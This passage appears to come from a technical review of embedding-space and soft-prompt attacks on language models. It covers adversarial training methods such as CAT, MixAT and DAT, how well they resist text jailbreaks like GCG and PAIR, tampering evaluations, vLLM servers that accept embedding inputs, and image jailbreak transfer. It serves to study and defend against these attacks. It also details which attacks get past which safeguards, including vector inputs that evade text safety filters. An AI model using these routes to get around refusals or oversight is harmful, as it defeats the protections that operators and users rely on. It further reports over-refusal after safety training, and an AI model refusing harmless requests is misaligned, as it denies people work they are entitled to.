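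As a control, the auditor also needs to run the same attack on a model that was never trained on the information. This is easy with invented facts, because any model trained before they were published will do. For real facts, such a model is rarely available, since it would have to be trained from scratch without the data. An auditor could instead compare true and false answers in the same model. For a question about a character's birthplace, the auditor would train soft prompts to produce the correct town and several other towns, then compare how many training steps each took. In the cramming experiments of Tarasov and colleagues, tokens with lower probability under the model tended to take more steps, so the step counts may be informative even when every attack succeeds. The comparison would need many questions, because some towns are more probable than others for unrelated reasons.

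A control should get as many attempts as the attack. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) tests whether steering vectors can recover deleted knowledge, and for each of 25 questions it randomly samples 500 completions with steering and 500 without. The completions without steering show how often random sampling alone gives the right answer, so the difference between the two sets measures what steering adds.

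Held-out questions keep the audit's answers out of the prompt. In another test, *The Geometry of Ignorance* sets aside 25 question–answer pairs for evaluation and puts five examples from the remaining pairs before each evaluation question. The examples could still give clues. For instance, an author's birthplace may suggest the language of that author's books. The test also counts any reply with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.30 as correct, and a wrong answer in the right form can easily reach that score. Comparing the results with those of a model never trained on these authors would help with both problems, because that model could also use the clues and imitate the form.

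When the target includes the answer, limiting the number of soft tokens doesn't stop the prompt from supplying that answer, since a single soft token can force a model to output 150 random characters. Using one soft prompt for many questions is a stricter limit. If a vector can supply 5,000 bits and is shared among 1,000 unrelated answers, it can supply only five bits per answer on average, too few to specify most names. This restriction need not weaken an attack, since universal prompts recovered more than individual ones in the Harry Potter experiment.

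Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the soft tokens from their attack, to distinguish those optimized on the original models from those optimized on models trained on TOFU. The classifier fit its training examples but did not give clear results for soft tokens from unlearned models.

Auditing what a model knows also can't always establish what data its developers used. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that training with and without a given example can produce the same final model, in which case no test of the weights could reveal whether the example was used. They suggest that people who need to know may have to rely on verified records of the training process.

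### Soft-prompt size as a measure of accessibility

An evaluator may also want to know how easily a model can do something, beyond whether it can be made to do it at all. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes to measure this by the number of soft tokens needed. Let L(n) be the lowest loss on a task with n soft tokens. The conditional distance to the ability is the smallest n for which

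L(n) ≤ T

where T is a chosen standard of performance. If there is no natural standard, Nordby instead looks for saturation, the point after which another soft token lowers the loss by no more than some small amount ε:

L(n) − L(n+1) ≤ ε

(The paper prints this subtraction in the opposite order, which would make the condition true whenever another token helps.)

Chen and colleagues also counted soft tokens, but they fitted each prompt to a single answer. Nordby trains each prompt on a whole task, using between 11 million and 43 million tokens of data, and measures the loss on new data. For tasks with varied examples, the prompt can't simply store the answers, so the model must use some of its own abilities to reach a low loss.

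The tests used small Pythia models, with 70 million to 410 million weights, and TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion. The table shows the loss on several tasks as the soft prompt gets longer.

| Task and model | 0 soft tokens | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text, Pythia-410M | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeating a one-token string, Pythia-410M | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
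| Repeating a nine-token string, Pythia-410M | 15.46 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.0023 |
| Predicting a token eight places ahead, Pythia-410M | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Finding a path on a grid, Pythia-410M | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predicting chess moves, Pythia-160M | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

A model needs almost no prompting to repeat a single token, and a longer prompt to repeat nine. Each task uses a fixed string, so the prompt can contain it. Predicting a token eight places ahead stays difficult even with 64 soft tokens, presumably because the intervening text is often unpredictable.

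The first row tests for hidden ability. Pythia's training already optimized it to predict ordinary text, so a soft prompt should not improve its predictions. If one did, the model might be predicting less well than it could, and one worrying explanation would be that it was hiding an ability. Nordby found no improvement on text from Pythia's original training set.

Having a gradient does not guarantee that the optimizer finds the best soft prompt, so Nordby goes too far in arguing that a model can't hide its workings from soft prompts because gradients pass through the whole network. In Nordby's own results, 64 soft tokens did worse than 16 on the grid task, and with 16 soft tokens Pythia-410M repeated a five-token string less accurately than a nine-token one. Nordby attributes such results to unstable or unfinished training. The measured number of soft tokens is therefore at best an upper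 limit on the number needed, and a failure to reach the standard does not prove that the ability is absent.

In chess, Pythia-160M's loss kept falling as the soft prompt got longer, reaching 0.910 with 1,024 tokens, but even the best version struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the model has little chess ability and that the prompt combined unrelated parts of the network to imitate surface features, such as the notation for moves. A falling loss can therefore reflect something the prompt has taught the model, so an evaluator has to check the behavior itself.

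The number of soft tokens can also understate how much was learned in training. In the chess task, a separate small network calculates each soft token from the two players' ratings. Each network's last layer has 128 × 768 = 98,304 adjustable weights, so 1,024 networks have about 100 million in their last layers alone, compared with 160 million in the model itself. Comparisons between models have a similar problem. One soft token lowered the loss for repeating a single token to 1.81 in Pythia-70M and 0.158 in Pythia-410M, but a soft token in the larger model contains twice as many numbers.

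Nordby tested whether a soft prompt could undo TinyLlama's chat training and return the model to predicting ordinary text. Without a soft prompt, the chat model had a loss of 2.334 on web text, compared with 2.310 for the version before chat training. Four soft tokens lowered the chat model's loss to 2.307. As a control, the earlier version received the same treatment, and it improved too. The chat model's lower loss therefore does not show that chat training was completely undone, because the soft prompt had also adapted the model to a new collection of text.

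With 64 soft tokens each, the losses were 2.294 and 2.285. The difference between the two versions had shrunk by about two thirds, so the soft prompt had undone much of the effect of chat training on this measure. The chat model still tended to write dialogues, but it was more willing to go along with questionable requests.

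## Whether resistance to vector attacks carries over to text attacks

Developers can also run vector attacks during training, to teach a model to refuse even when someone manipulates its input vectors. Vector attacks are much faster than searches over text, so if resistance to them carried over to text attacks, developers would have a fast way to protect and test models against text attacks.

### What resistance to vectors implies

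Every hard prompt of n tokens is also a soft prompt of length n. So if no soft prompt of length n makes a model produce a harmful output, no text of n tokens does either, though a longer text still might. No model tested so far has such resistance. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues ran an attack with no limit on how far the vectors could move. The attack succeeded against every model they tried, including those they had trained to resist vector attacks. This is to be expected, since one free vector can make a model output hundreds of random words. A model that resisted every soft prompt would have to be much less susceptible to free vectors in general.

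A model would also resist all texts of a given length if it resisted every soft prompt of that length whose vectors lie in the convex hull of the embedding table, because the hull contains every token's embedding. This is a weaker condition than resisting all soft prompts, but a failed search for an attack still can't prove that a model meets it, because the hull contains infinitely many points.

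Most defenses aim to make a model resist small changes to the vectors in a given prompt. A model with this resistance can still be vulnerable to text attacks, as the toy model with four tokens shows. The prompt (1,0), (1,0) has the average (1,0), which is 0.58 from the target point. If an attacker may move each vector by at most 0.3, the average also moves by at most 0.3 and stays at least 0.28 from the target. This is outside the tolerance of 0.25, so every such attack fails. But replacing the second token with (0,1) gives the average (0.5, 0.5), which produces the target output. The replacement moves one vector by 1.41, far more than the limit of 0.3.

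Real token vectors are also far apart compared with the perturbations researchers usually study. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves properties of a small model, BERT-tiny, that hold when no number in an input vector changes by more than 0.001. The closest two of the model's 30,522 tokens differ by 0.030 in some number, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor is 0.106, so the guarantee doesn't cover any word substitution. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) points out that replacing a token changes one position by a large amount, while a perturbation of this kind changes all positions by a small amount.

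Many text attacks also add tokens to the request or rewrite it completely, and a perturbation of the existing vectors can't do either. So if training on small perturbations protects a model against text attacks, the model must be generalizing beyond the inputs it was trained on.

### Training on perturbed vectors

In adversarial training, a developer attacks the model while training it and rewards it for responding safely anyway. An earlier method, R2D2, used the token search GCG for these attacks, so training took a great deal of compute. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with gradient descent on input vectors and called their method continuous adversarial training (CAT).

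Each safety example consists of a harmful request x, the harmful reply ŷ that an attacker would want, and the refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." Training repeats three steps:

1. Add a perturbation δᵢ to the vector of each token in the request.
2. Adjust the perturbations ten times to make the harmful reply more probable, using the gradient of log p(ŷ | x + δ). No δᵢ may become longer than a fixed radius ε.
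3. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the model's weights to lower the loss.

Apart from the weights on its terms, the loss is

L = −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(u | z)

The first term makes the refusal more probable under attack and the second makes the harmful reply less probable. In the third term, z is an ordinary request and u is a good answer to it. Without this term, a model can lower its loss by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one and nearly switched off the first two terms once these passed a cutoff.

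The radius ε is between 5% and 30% of the average length of a token vector, depending on the model. Two token vectors of average length at right angles are 141% of that length apart, so the perturbations normally do not reach another token's vector.

A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary examples. Let h be the log-probability of the refusal minus that of the harmful reply in the trained model under attack, less the same difference in the original model without an attack. CAPO minimizes (h − 1/(2β))², so with β = 0.25 the target is h = 2. At that target, the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful reply's is about 7.4 times what it was in the original model. The loss rises again if h goes above the target, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

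One attack in R2D2 takes 2,570 forward and backward passes through the network, while one in CAT takes 20. Xhonneux and colleagues count 165.6 million passes in all of training for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The 299-fold reduction they highlight is for CAPO, and by the same counts the reduction for CAT is about 708-fold. The saving in money is smaller. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a later training method, estimates that training the 7-billion-weight model Zephyr costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

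### The effect on text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues tested their models with three text attacks on 40 harmful requests. GCG adds an optimized suffix to the request. AutoDAN evolves a prompt through random changes and selection, and PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request until it works. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded before and after CAT.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
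|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Training on small perturbations thus gave strong protection against suffixes the models had not been trained on. This protection depended on the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the CAPO loss but without perturbations, GCG's success rate changed by only 2.5 percentage points, or one request.

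Protection against PAIR was much less reliable, and even the good result for Zephyr may depend on how the attack was run. *MixAT* reports that PAIR succeeded on 42.5% of requests against the released CAT version of Zephyr, while the table shows 10%.

The models also became less useful. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of a set of harmless requests before CAT and 65% afterward. The set included requests such as "Tell me a story", phrased in the same style as the harmful ones.

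Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under vector attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest that vector attacks could replace some compute-intensive tests. All the models compared were versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that there were only four, since with four points the p-value of a correlation r is 1 − |r|. Four versions of one model are too few to show that the relationship holds across different models.

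### A theory of why it carries over

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the first theoretical explanation. They study a transformer with one linear attention layer, which sees N examples of a linear function and has to predict the function's value at a new point. A matrix W turns each example into an embedding. Training perturbs the embeddings by up to ε, and a test attack then changes the last M examples themselves by up to ρ. Fu and Wang prove that the error under the test attack is at most of the order of

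(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much it stretches different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius ε makes the bound smaller, so in this model, training on perturbed embeddings does protect against attacks on the input.

But the inputs in this theory are real-valued vectors, and the test attack moves them by a limited amount. The theorem therefore connects two continuous attacks and doesn't explain why protection would extend to replacing one token with another.

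A model can also improve its bound by ignoring its input. In Fu and Wang's formula, the trained model's prediction shrinks toward zero as ε grows with W fixed, whatever the examples are. An attacker can't manipulate a model that always predicts zero, and its error is constant. Likewise, a chat model that refuses every request is safe because its response doesn't depend on the request.

CAT can make a model much less useful. The usefulness score here is how often a judge preferred a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. On Mistral 7B, CAT lowered GCG's success rate from 74.6% to 7.4%, but it also lowered the usefulness score from 91% to 16%. On Llama 2 7B, the score fell less, from 87% to 68%, but a suffix search called BEAST worked almost as well after training (17.2%) as before (18.2%).

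Fu and Wang propose adding a penalty on the variance of the singular values of the embedding table. With this penalty, Mistral's usefulness score was 29% and its resistance was about the same as with CAT. But they also reduced the weight of the safety loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself make a model more useful. Changing the size of the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 made no consistent difference, and they don't report a run with the lower weight and no penalty. So the experiment doesn't show that the penalty caused the improvement.

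### Rewording as the weak point

*MixAT* combines both kinds of attack in training. For about half of the training batches, a language model first rewrites the harmful requests using one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority. *MixAT* then perturbs the vectors of the rewritten requests as CAT does. The perturbations are still small, but they now start from many wordings of each request.

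The results for Llama 3 8B show what each part contributes. The column "Rewritten text only" is for training on rewritten requests without perturbing any vectors.

| Attack | No defense | CAT | Rewritten text only | *MixAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25% | 0% | 22.5% | 0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 82.5% | 5% | 40% | 0% |
| GCG | 47.5% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 22.5% |
| AutoDAN | 22.5% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
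| Persuasive rewriting | 45% | 30% | 2.5% | 0% |
| TAP | 47.5% | 47.5% | 15% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 70% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| At least one of these | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% |

CAT stopped most attacks that leave the request recognizable, such as adding a suffix or placing the request in a fixed template. It did nothing against PAIR and TAP, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Training on rewritten text had roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

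The last row matters most for safety, because an attacker can try every method. Across four models with 7 to 32 billion weights, at least one attack worked on 67.5% to 92.5% of requests after CAT alone, and on 7.5% to 25% after *MixAT*. These figures come from 40 requests per model, so a result of 25% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

Adding some GCG suffixes to the training lowered the figure for Llama 3 from 25% to 15%, but took about eight times as much compute. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on suffixes also protects against much longer ones, up to roughly the square of the training length.

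*MixAT* also makes the model less useful. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama 3 complied with 98% before training, 48.4% after CAT and 40% after *MixAT*.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that two separate errors leave a model vulnerable. The training attack may not find the worst perturbation of a given request, or the training set may lack the kinds of requests that people will send. Perturbing vectors helps only with the first error. A model may therefore refuse a request with an optimized suffix but answer the same request when it is put in the past tense or in another language.

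Distributional adversarial training (DAT) covers more wordings by using a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given the beginning of a harmful reply, the diffusion model writes prompts that could have come before it. For each harmful behavior in the training set, DAT generates 1,000 prompts, keeps the 16 most effective, and runs CAT on those.

The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful behaviors. Best-of-N makes many random changes to a prompt and tries each version, and inpainting is the attack that uses the diffusion model. A behavior counts in the last column if any of five attacks worked.

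| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| *MixAT* with GCG | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts without perturbation | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Vector perturbations again account for the protection against changes that stay close to the original text. Best-of-N succeeded on 88% of the behaviors without these perturbations and on none with them.

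The comparison favors DAT because its training prompts came from the same procedure as the inpainting attack, while the other models were not trained on such prompts. The comparison also suggests that the success rate for "any attack" depends heavily on which attacks are included. For *MixAT* with GCG on Llama 3, that rate was 15% in its own tests and 77% here, mostly because of one new attack, though the requests and the judge also differed. A new kind of attack could similarly raise DAT's rate, which is 36% here.

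Hu and colleagues also did not limit the radius of the training perturbations, only the number of steps used to find them. Their version of CAT still failed against inpainting, so a small radius is probably not the main reason that rewording attacks succeed.

### Ranking models with cheap tests

Vector attacks might still help predict which models are vulnerable to text attacks. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* on 33 open models, most with fewer than 10 billion weights. The models included versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi, some trained with circuit breaking or continuous adversarial training.

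As the standard of comparison, they ran six text attacks on 300 harmful requests. The attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, BEAST, a model trained to write suffixes, and a collection of human-written templates. Together they produced 727 prompts for each request, and a request counted as broken if any of them worked. They compared the results with three cheap tests:

- The direct test sends the harmful request unchanged.
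- The prefilling test also writes the first words of an affirmative reply for the model to continue.
- The embedding test runs an embedding-space attack.

The full set of attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on one GPU. The embedding test took about 5 seconds, and the other two took about 1 second.

The direct test, which sends models plain text requests, best predicted which models would be more resistant to text attacks. Across model families, its rank correlation with the full set of attacks was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. With fewer than 50 requests, however, the embedding test ranked the models better, because robust models answer so few plain requests that a small sample often contains no successes. If a model answers 1% of such requests, the chance of seeing no successes is 61% with 50 requests and 5% with 300.

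A good ranking does not show how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose three models answer 0.3%, 1% and 4% of plain requests, and the full attacks succeed on 40%, 70% and 95%. The rank correlation is 1, and it would still be 1 if the full attacks succeeded on only 2%, 5% and 9%. In the experiment, most models answered fewer than 5% of plain requests, even when the full attacks often succeeded, so the plain-request rate would have been far too low an estimate of the risk.

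Estimating a success rate requires fitting a curve to models that have been through the full attacks. The embedding test was better suited to this, with a linear correlation of 0.87, but the typical error would still be about half the spread in success rates across models. If that spread were a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, estimates would typically be off by about 15. The fitted line would also apply only to these six attacks, and the results of Hu and colleagues show how much difference one more attack can make.

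To be useful for predicting resistance to text attacks, a vector attack must also be weak enough to fail sometimes. If it succeeds on every request for every model, its results don't show which models are more resistant.

### Stronger access as a margin of safety

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing a model under harsher conditions than it will face, as engineers do with buildings. An evaluator who can change activations or weights may expose weaknesses that a search over text would miss.

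They started from Llama 3 8B and used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved versions at several stages of training and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model with five text attacks and six kinds of tampering. Two of the tampering attacks perturbed the input vectors or the activations at a later layer, within a limited radius. The others removed some of the weights or briefly fine-tuned the model on unrelated text or biology papers. Each attack had to work for many questions at once, so it could not easily supply the answers itself.

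When the two perturbation attacks recovered more knowledge from a model, the best text attack tended to recover more too. The perturbation attacks therefore helped to predict vulnerability to text attacks, but they did not give an upper bound on it. For a cautious estimate, Che and colleagues used the better of two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers. It recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack in 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the UK AI Security Institute's own attack, which the models' defenders had not seen, in 60 of the 65.

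The estimate can be extremely cautious. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology for the best version from each of three of the methods. Guessing gives about 25%, and the original model scored 70%.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
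| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |

Text attacks recovered almost nothing from the model trained with representation rerouting (also called circuit breaking), while tampering restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. Much of this knowledge must still have been in the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, and one step is very unlikely to teach that much. But this doesn't show whether any text could bring the knowledge out.

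How far the pattern extends is also unclear. All the models came from Llama 3 8B, and many were successive versions from the same training run, so they are not 65 independent cases. The correlations were weaker for the Institute's attack, where only removing weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text still predicted success well. In a second experiment on refusal, with nine models, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and their five text attacks, though fine-tuning again tended to do better than text. Each comparison used only the best text attack tried, so 64 successes out of 65 do not guarantee that fine-tuning exceeds what text could do.

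### When a vector attack fails or succeeds

An evaluation of the circuit-breaking defense shows that a failed vector attack can be misleading. The defense's developers reported that an unlimited embedding-space attack succeeded on only 15.7% of requests for their Mistral model and 9.6% for their Llama 3 model. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) found these low rates suspicious because unlimited attacks nearly always succeed in other fields.

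They made three changes to the attack. They replaced the optimizer, which had been very sensitive to its step size, with one that uses only the sign of each gradient. They also started from the vectors of a sentence asking the model to follow instructions, instead of a row of "x" tokens. With the original starting point, the models tended to produce the desired opening and then continue with more x's. These two changes raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. Finally, they generated 20 replies during each attack and counted the attack as a success if any of them was harmful, which raised both rates to 100%.

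The models had not changed, so the low figures reflected a poor attack. A defense can make this problem more likely by changing the network so that its gradients no longer point toward a solution that still exists. Xhonneux and colleagues checked for this by confirming that an attack with no limit on its radius still worked on their models. If such an attack fails, the evaluator should suspect the attack first. If it works, a failure within a small radius is more credible, but it is still weak evidence about text outside that radius.

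A successful vector attack can overstate what users who can send only text could achieve. Schwinn and Geisler call such attacks unrealistically strong as a threat to proprietary models. In the Llama 2 model that Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAT, unconstrained vectors produced an affirmative opening for every harmful request, but among text attacks, GCG succeeded on 5% of requests, and AutoDAN and PAIR on none. In steering experiments by Mishra and colleagues, the adversarially trained Llama 3 was also vulnerable to an internal change but not to the one text-level intervention they tried.

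GCG found suffixes that worked for 5% of requests on that Llama 2 model, so text attacks can succeed on at least that share. Better text attacks could show that the share is higher. The vector attack doesn't give a useful upper limit because it succeeds on every request.

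## Who can feed vectors to a deployed model

A vector attack requires the attacker to write numbers directly into the model's input. Whether a user of a deployed system can do that depends on how the developer or operator provides access to the model.

### Published weights and text-only services

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can set its input vectors, steer its activations or fine-tune it. Soft prompts therefore mainly make an existing risk easier to exploit. Schwinn and colleagues found with Llama 2 that training a soft prompt takes fewer steps than fine-tuning and requires no harmful replies to train on. A soft prompt is also easy to share. Eighty soft tokens of 3,072 numbers each take up about half a megabyte, while a full copy of a model with 3 billion weights takes up about six gigabytes. People can also share fine-tuning as small add-on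 matrices, which narrows this advantage. But fine-tuning can teach a model a large body of new material, and a short soft prompt hardly can. Fine-tuning is therefore the more important test for a developer deciding whether to publish weights, and soft prompts are a quick first check.

Most commercial services accept only text, images and sound from their users. If an attacker can send only text, a successful soft prompt matters only if some text has the same effect and the attacker can find it. Soft prompts can help with the search, as when Schwinn and colleagues used one to make Llama 2 write text prompts for attacking itself, but the attacker must still send the service tokens.

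### Servers that accept vectors

Some serving software lets users skip the embedding table. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, accepts requests that contain vectors in place of text if the operator turns this option on (vLLM, *Prompt Embedding Inputs*). Both of the server's main interfaces, Completions and Chat Completions, now accept vectors. An earlier version of the documentation, vLLM's *Prompt embeds*, listed only Completions.

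The Completions interface gives the user more control than Chat Completions. It adds no chat template, so the user supplies every vector, including those for the system prompt and the markers that separate speakers. Chat Completions puts the template around the user's vectors, which can appear anywhere inside a message.

Operators have ordinary reasons to accept input vectors. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* suggests the feature for vectors that another system, such as an image encoder or a document-retrieval pipeline, has already computed. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* recommends it for privacy, because an application can convert sensitive text to vectors before sending it. If those vectors come straight from the model's embedding table, the conversion hides little from the server's operator, who has the same table and can match each vector to its token.

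A safety filter that checks incoming text can't check a request that supplies vectors instead of text. Rounding the vectors to the nearest tokens and filtering the result would not solve this, because Khashabi and colleagues trained working soft prompts that rounded to almost any text they chose.

The feature has also had ordinary software bugs. NVD's *CVE-2025-62164*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in vLLM from version 0.10.2 until 0.11.1. A malformed set of vectors could corrupt the server's memory, crash it, and possibly run the attacker's code. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* rates the flaw as important because anyone who could reach the server over a network could exploit it without logging in. According to a later advisory in Corgea's *vLLM introduced enhanced protection for CVE-2025-62164*, the first fix only turned the feature off by default.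 Servers with the feature turned on could still crash, and NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* lists a missing check as a problem in versions from 0.10.2 until 0.13.0. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557* describes another gap, fixed in version 0.26.0, that let requests with several sets of vectors get past the check.

These bugs threaten the server, not the model's refusal training. vLLM's warning to enable the feature only for trusted users also appears next to a note about crashes. But patching the software would not block soft prompts, because they are valid input.

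Operators are exposed if they have turned the feature on and let outsiders send requests directly to the server. An application that forwards only text to the server does not expose it in this way. An attacker also needs gradients to optimize a soft prompt, and therefore a copy of the weights, which they can get if the model is published.

A private fine-tuned version of a published model may not be safe either. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions during training. Soft prompts optimized on one version often worked just as well on others. An attacker could therefore optimize a soft prompt on the public original and send it to a company's fine-tuned copy, if its server accepts vectors.

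### What an image encoder can reach

Far more people can send a model an image than a list of vectors. A vision-language model cuts the image into small square patches. An encoder turns these into vectors, and a projector, usually a small network, converts each vector to the length the language model uses. The resulting vectors, called visual tokens, enter the language model alongside the table vectors of the text. Visual tokens are therefore soft tokens, but the user can choose them only indirectly, through the pixels. Sound can enter in a similar way.

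Visual tokens usually lie far from the vectors of words. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that a visual token typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with the closest word, where 1 means the same direction. For comparison, a random vector of 4,096 numbers would have a similarity of about 0.07 with the closest token in a vocabulary of 128,256.

So replacing each visual token with the nearest vocabulary token loses much of the image's meaning. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) looked up the nearest vocabulary tokens for visual tokens in 15 vision-language models. A judge model found a connection between the words and the image for only 32% of the visual tokens. The figure rose to 68% when the visual tokens were compared with the model's internal states for words within sentences. The language model can evidently use vectors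 that have a clear meaning but don't resemble any entry in its token embedding table.

An encoder still can't produce every vector. CLIP ViT-L/14, a common encoder, outputs 1,024 numbers per patch, while many language models with 7 billion weights take vectors of 4,096 numbers. A linear projector's outputs therefore lie in a flat slice of the full space with at most 1,024 dimensions. A nonlinear projector can bend the slice but can't add dimensions to it. Almost every vector in the full space, including a typical word's vector, lies outside this slice.

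This fits a failed attempt, reported in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), to make images and sounds that produce the same vectors as a written instruction. None came close. But an image can have the same effect on the output as a text without producing similar vectors.

The slice also has room for a lot of information. A 336 by 336 pixel image has 338,688 color values of 8 bits each, or 2.7 million bits. CLIP cuts the image into 576 patches. The same number of real tokens from the Llama 3 vocabulary would carry fewer than 9,800 bits.

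For free vectors, there is a proof that nothing is out of reach inside the network. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, study the type of block that most language models use, which computes

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x

A block turns an input vector x into x + f(LN(x)), where LN rescales x to a standard size and f is the rest of the block. To reach a target y, the input must satisfy x = y − f(LN(x)). The rescaling keeps f(LN(x)) below some length B, so the right-hand side maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + B around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one vector unchanged, and that vector is an input that gives y. The same holds for a stack of such blocks.

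The proof allows input values of any size, but pixel values have a fixed range, so an encoder's outputs are bounded and the guarantee does not extend to images. Jiang and Haghtalab also prove that an ordinary two-layer network, a common design for projectors, can be unable to produce some vectors whatever its input. They stress that even where a suitable input exists, there may be no efficient way to find it.

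Some models remove the continuous channel by replacing each image patch with the closest entry in a finite codebook, an approach discussed in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). With 8,192 entries, each image token carries 13 bits, and the image works much like text in a second vocabulary.

### Images that worked when text attacks failed

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues made an early comparison of the two kinds of input by trying to make chat models write short toxic phrases. Their two text attacks could each place 30 tokens in the user's message. The better attack, ARCA, succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had been trained against toxic output.

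They then attacked models that accept images, including two built on Vicuna. Optimizing the pixels worked every time on all four models and took only small changes to a random starting image. LLaVA needed the least change, about a third as much as the next most vulnerable model. An attack counted as successful if the reply just contained the chosen phrase. In a few of the text attacks, the model wrote the phrase and then took it back.

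These results could mean that no text would have worked or that ARCA searched poorly. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases with known solutions. They ran GPT-2 on many token sequences, each placed before a Wikipedia passage, and chose as targets the next tokens that came up about once in a million tries. ARCA found a solution in 11.1% of cases, and in 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution. Most of its failures were therefore part of the search gap.

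Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better searches would break text-only models too, because the image attacks had succeeded and existing searches had done poorly on the test cases. The first reason is much weaker than the second, since finding a vector that works does not imply that a text that works exists.

Within about a month, Zou and colleagues published GCG, which supported the conjecture. Suffixes that GCG optimized on open models also worked on commercial models that attackers could reach only through text. Gupta and colleagues put the average effect of suffixes from Vicuna at around 24% on four commercial models. The 8% figure was too low as a measure of what text could do.

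### Moving an image to another model

Most commercial developers keep their weights private, so an attacker can't compute gradients for an image. The attacker can instead optimize the image on open models and hope that it transfers to the private one. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on more than 40 open models.

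An image optimized on one model always broke that model, usually within 500 steps. It had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared the same encoder or language model. Optimizing one image on eight models at once broke all eight and took no more steps than breaking one, but it did not help break a ninth.

Images optimized to attack one model worked on another only when the two were near-copies. When two models started from identical weights and one then trained on additional data, an image made for one raised the other's score for harmful and helpful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score was about 87.5% on the model the image was made for. Images optimized on eight close relatives of a target worked almost as well as a direct attack. But they failed on a relative whose projector had gone through an extra training stage, which suggests that transfer depends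 heavily on the connection between encoder and language model.

Gupta and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Suppose two networks compute the same function, but the internal vectors of one are a random rotation of the other's. Any text has the same effect on both. A vector added inside the first network, however, points in an unrelated direction inside the second. If the vectors have H numbers, the average size of its effect there is about

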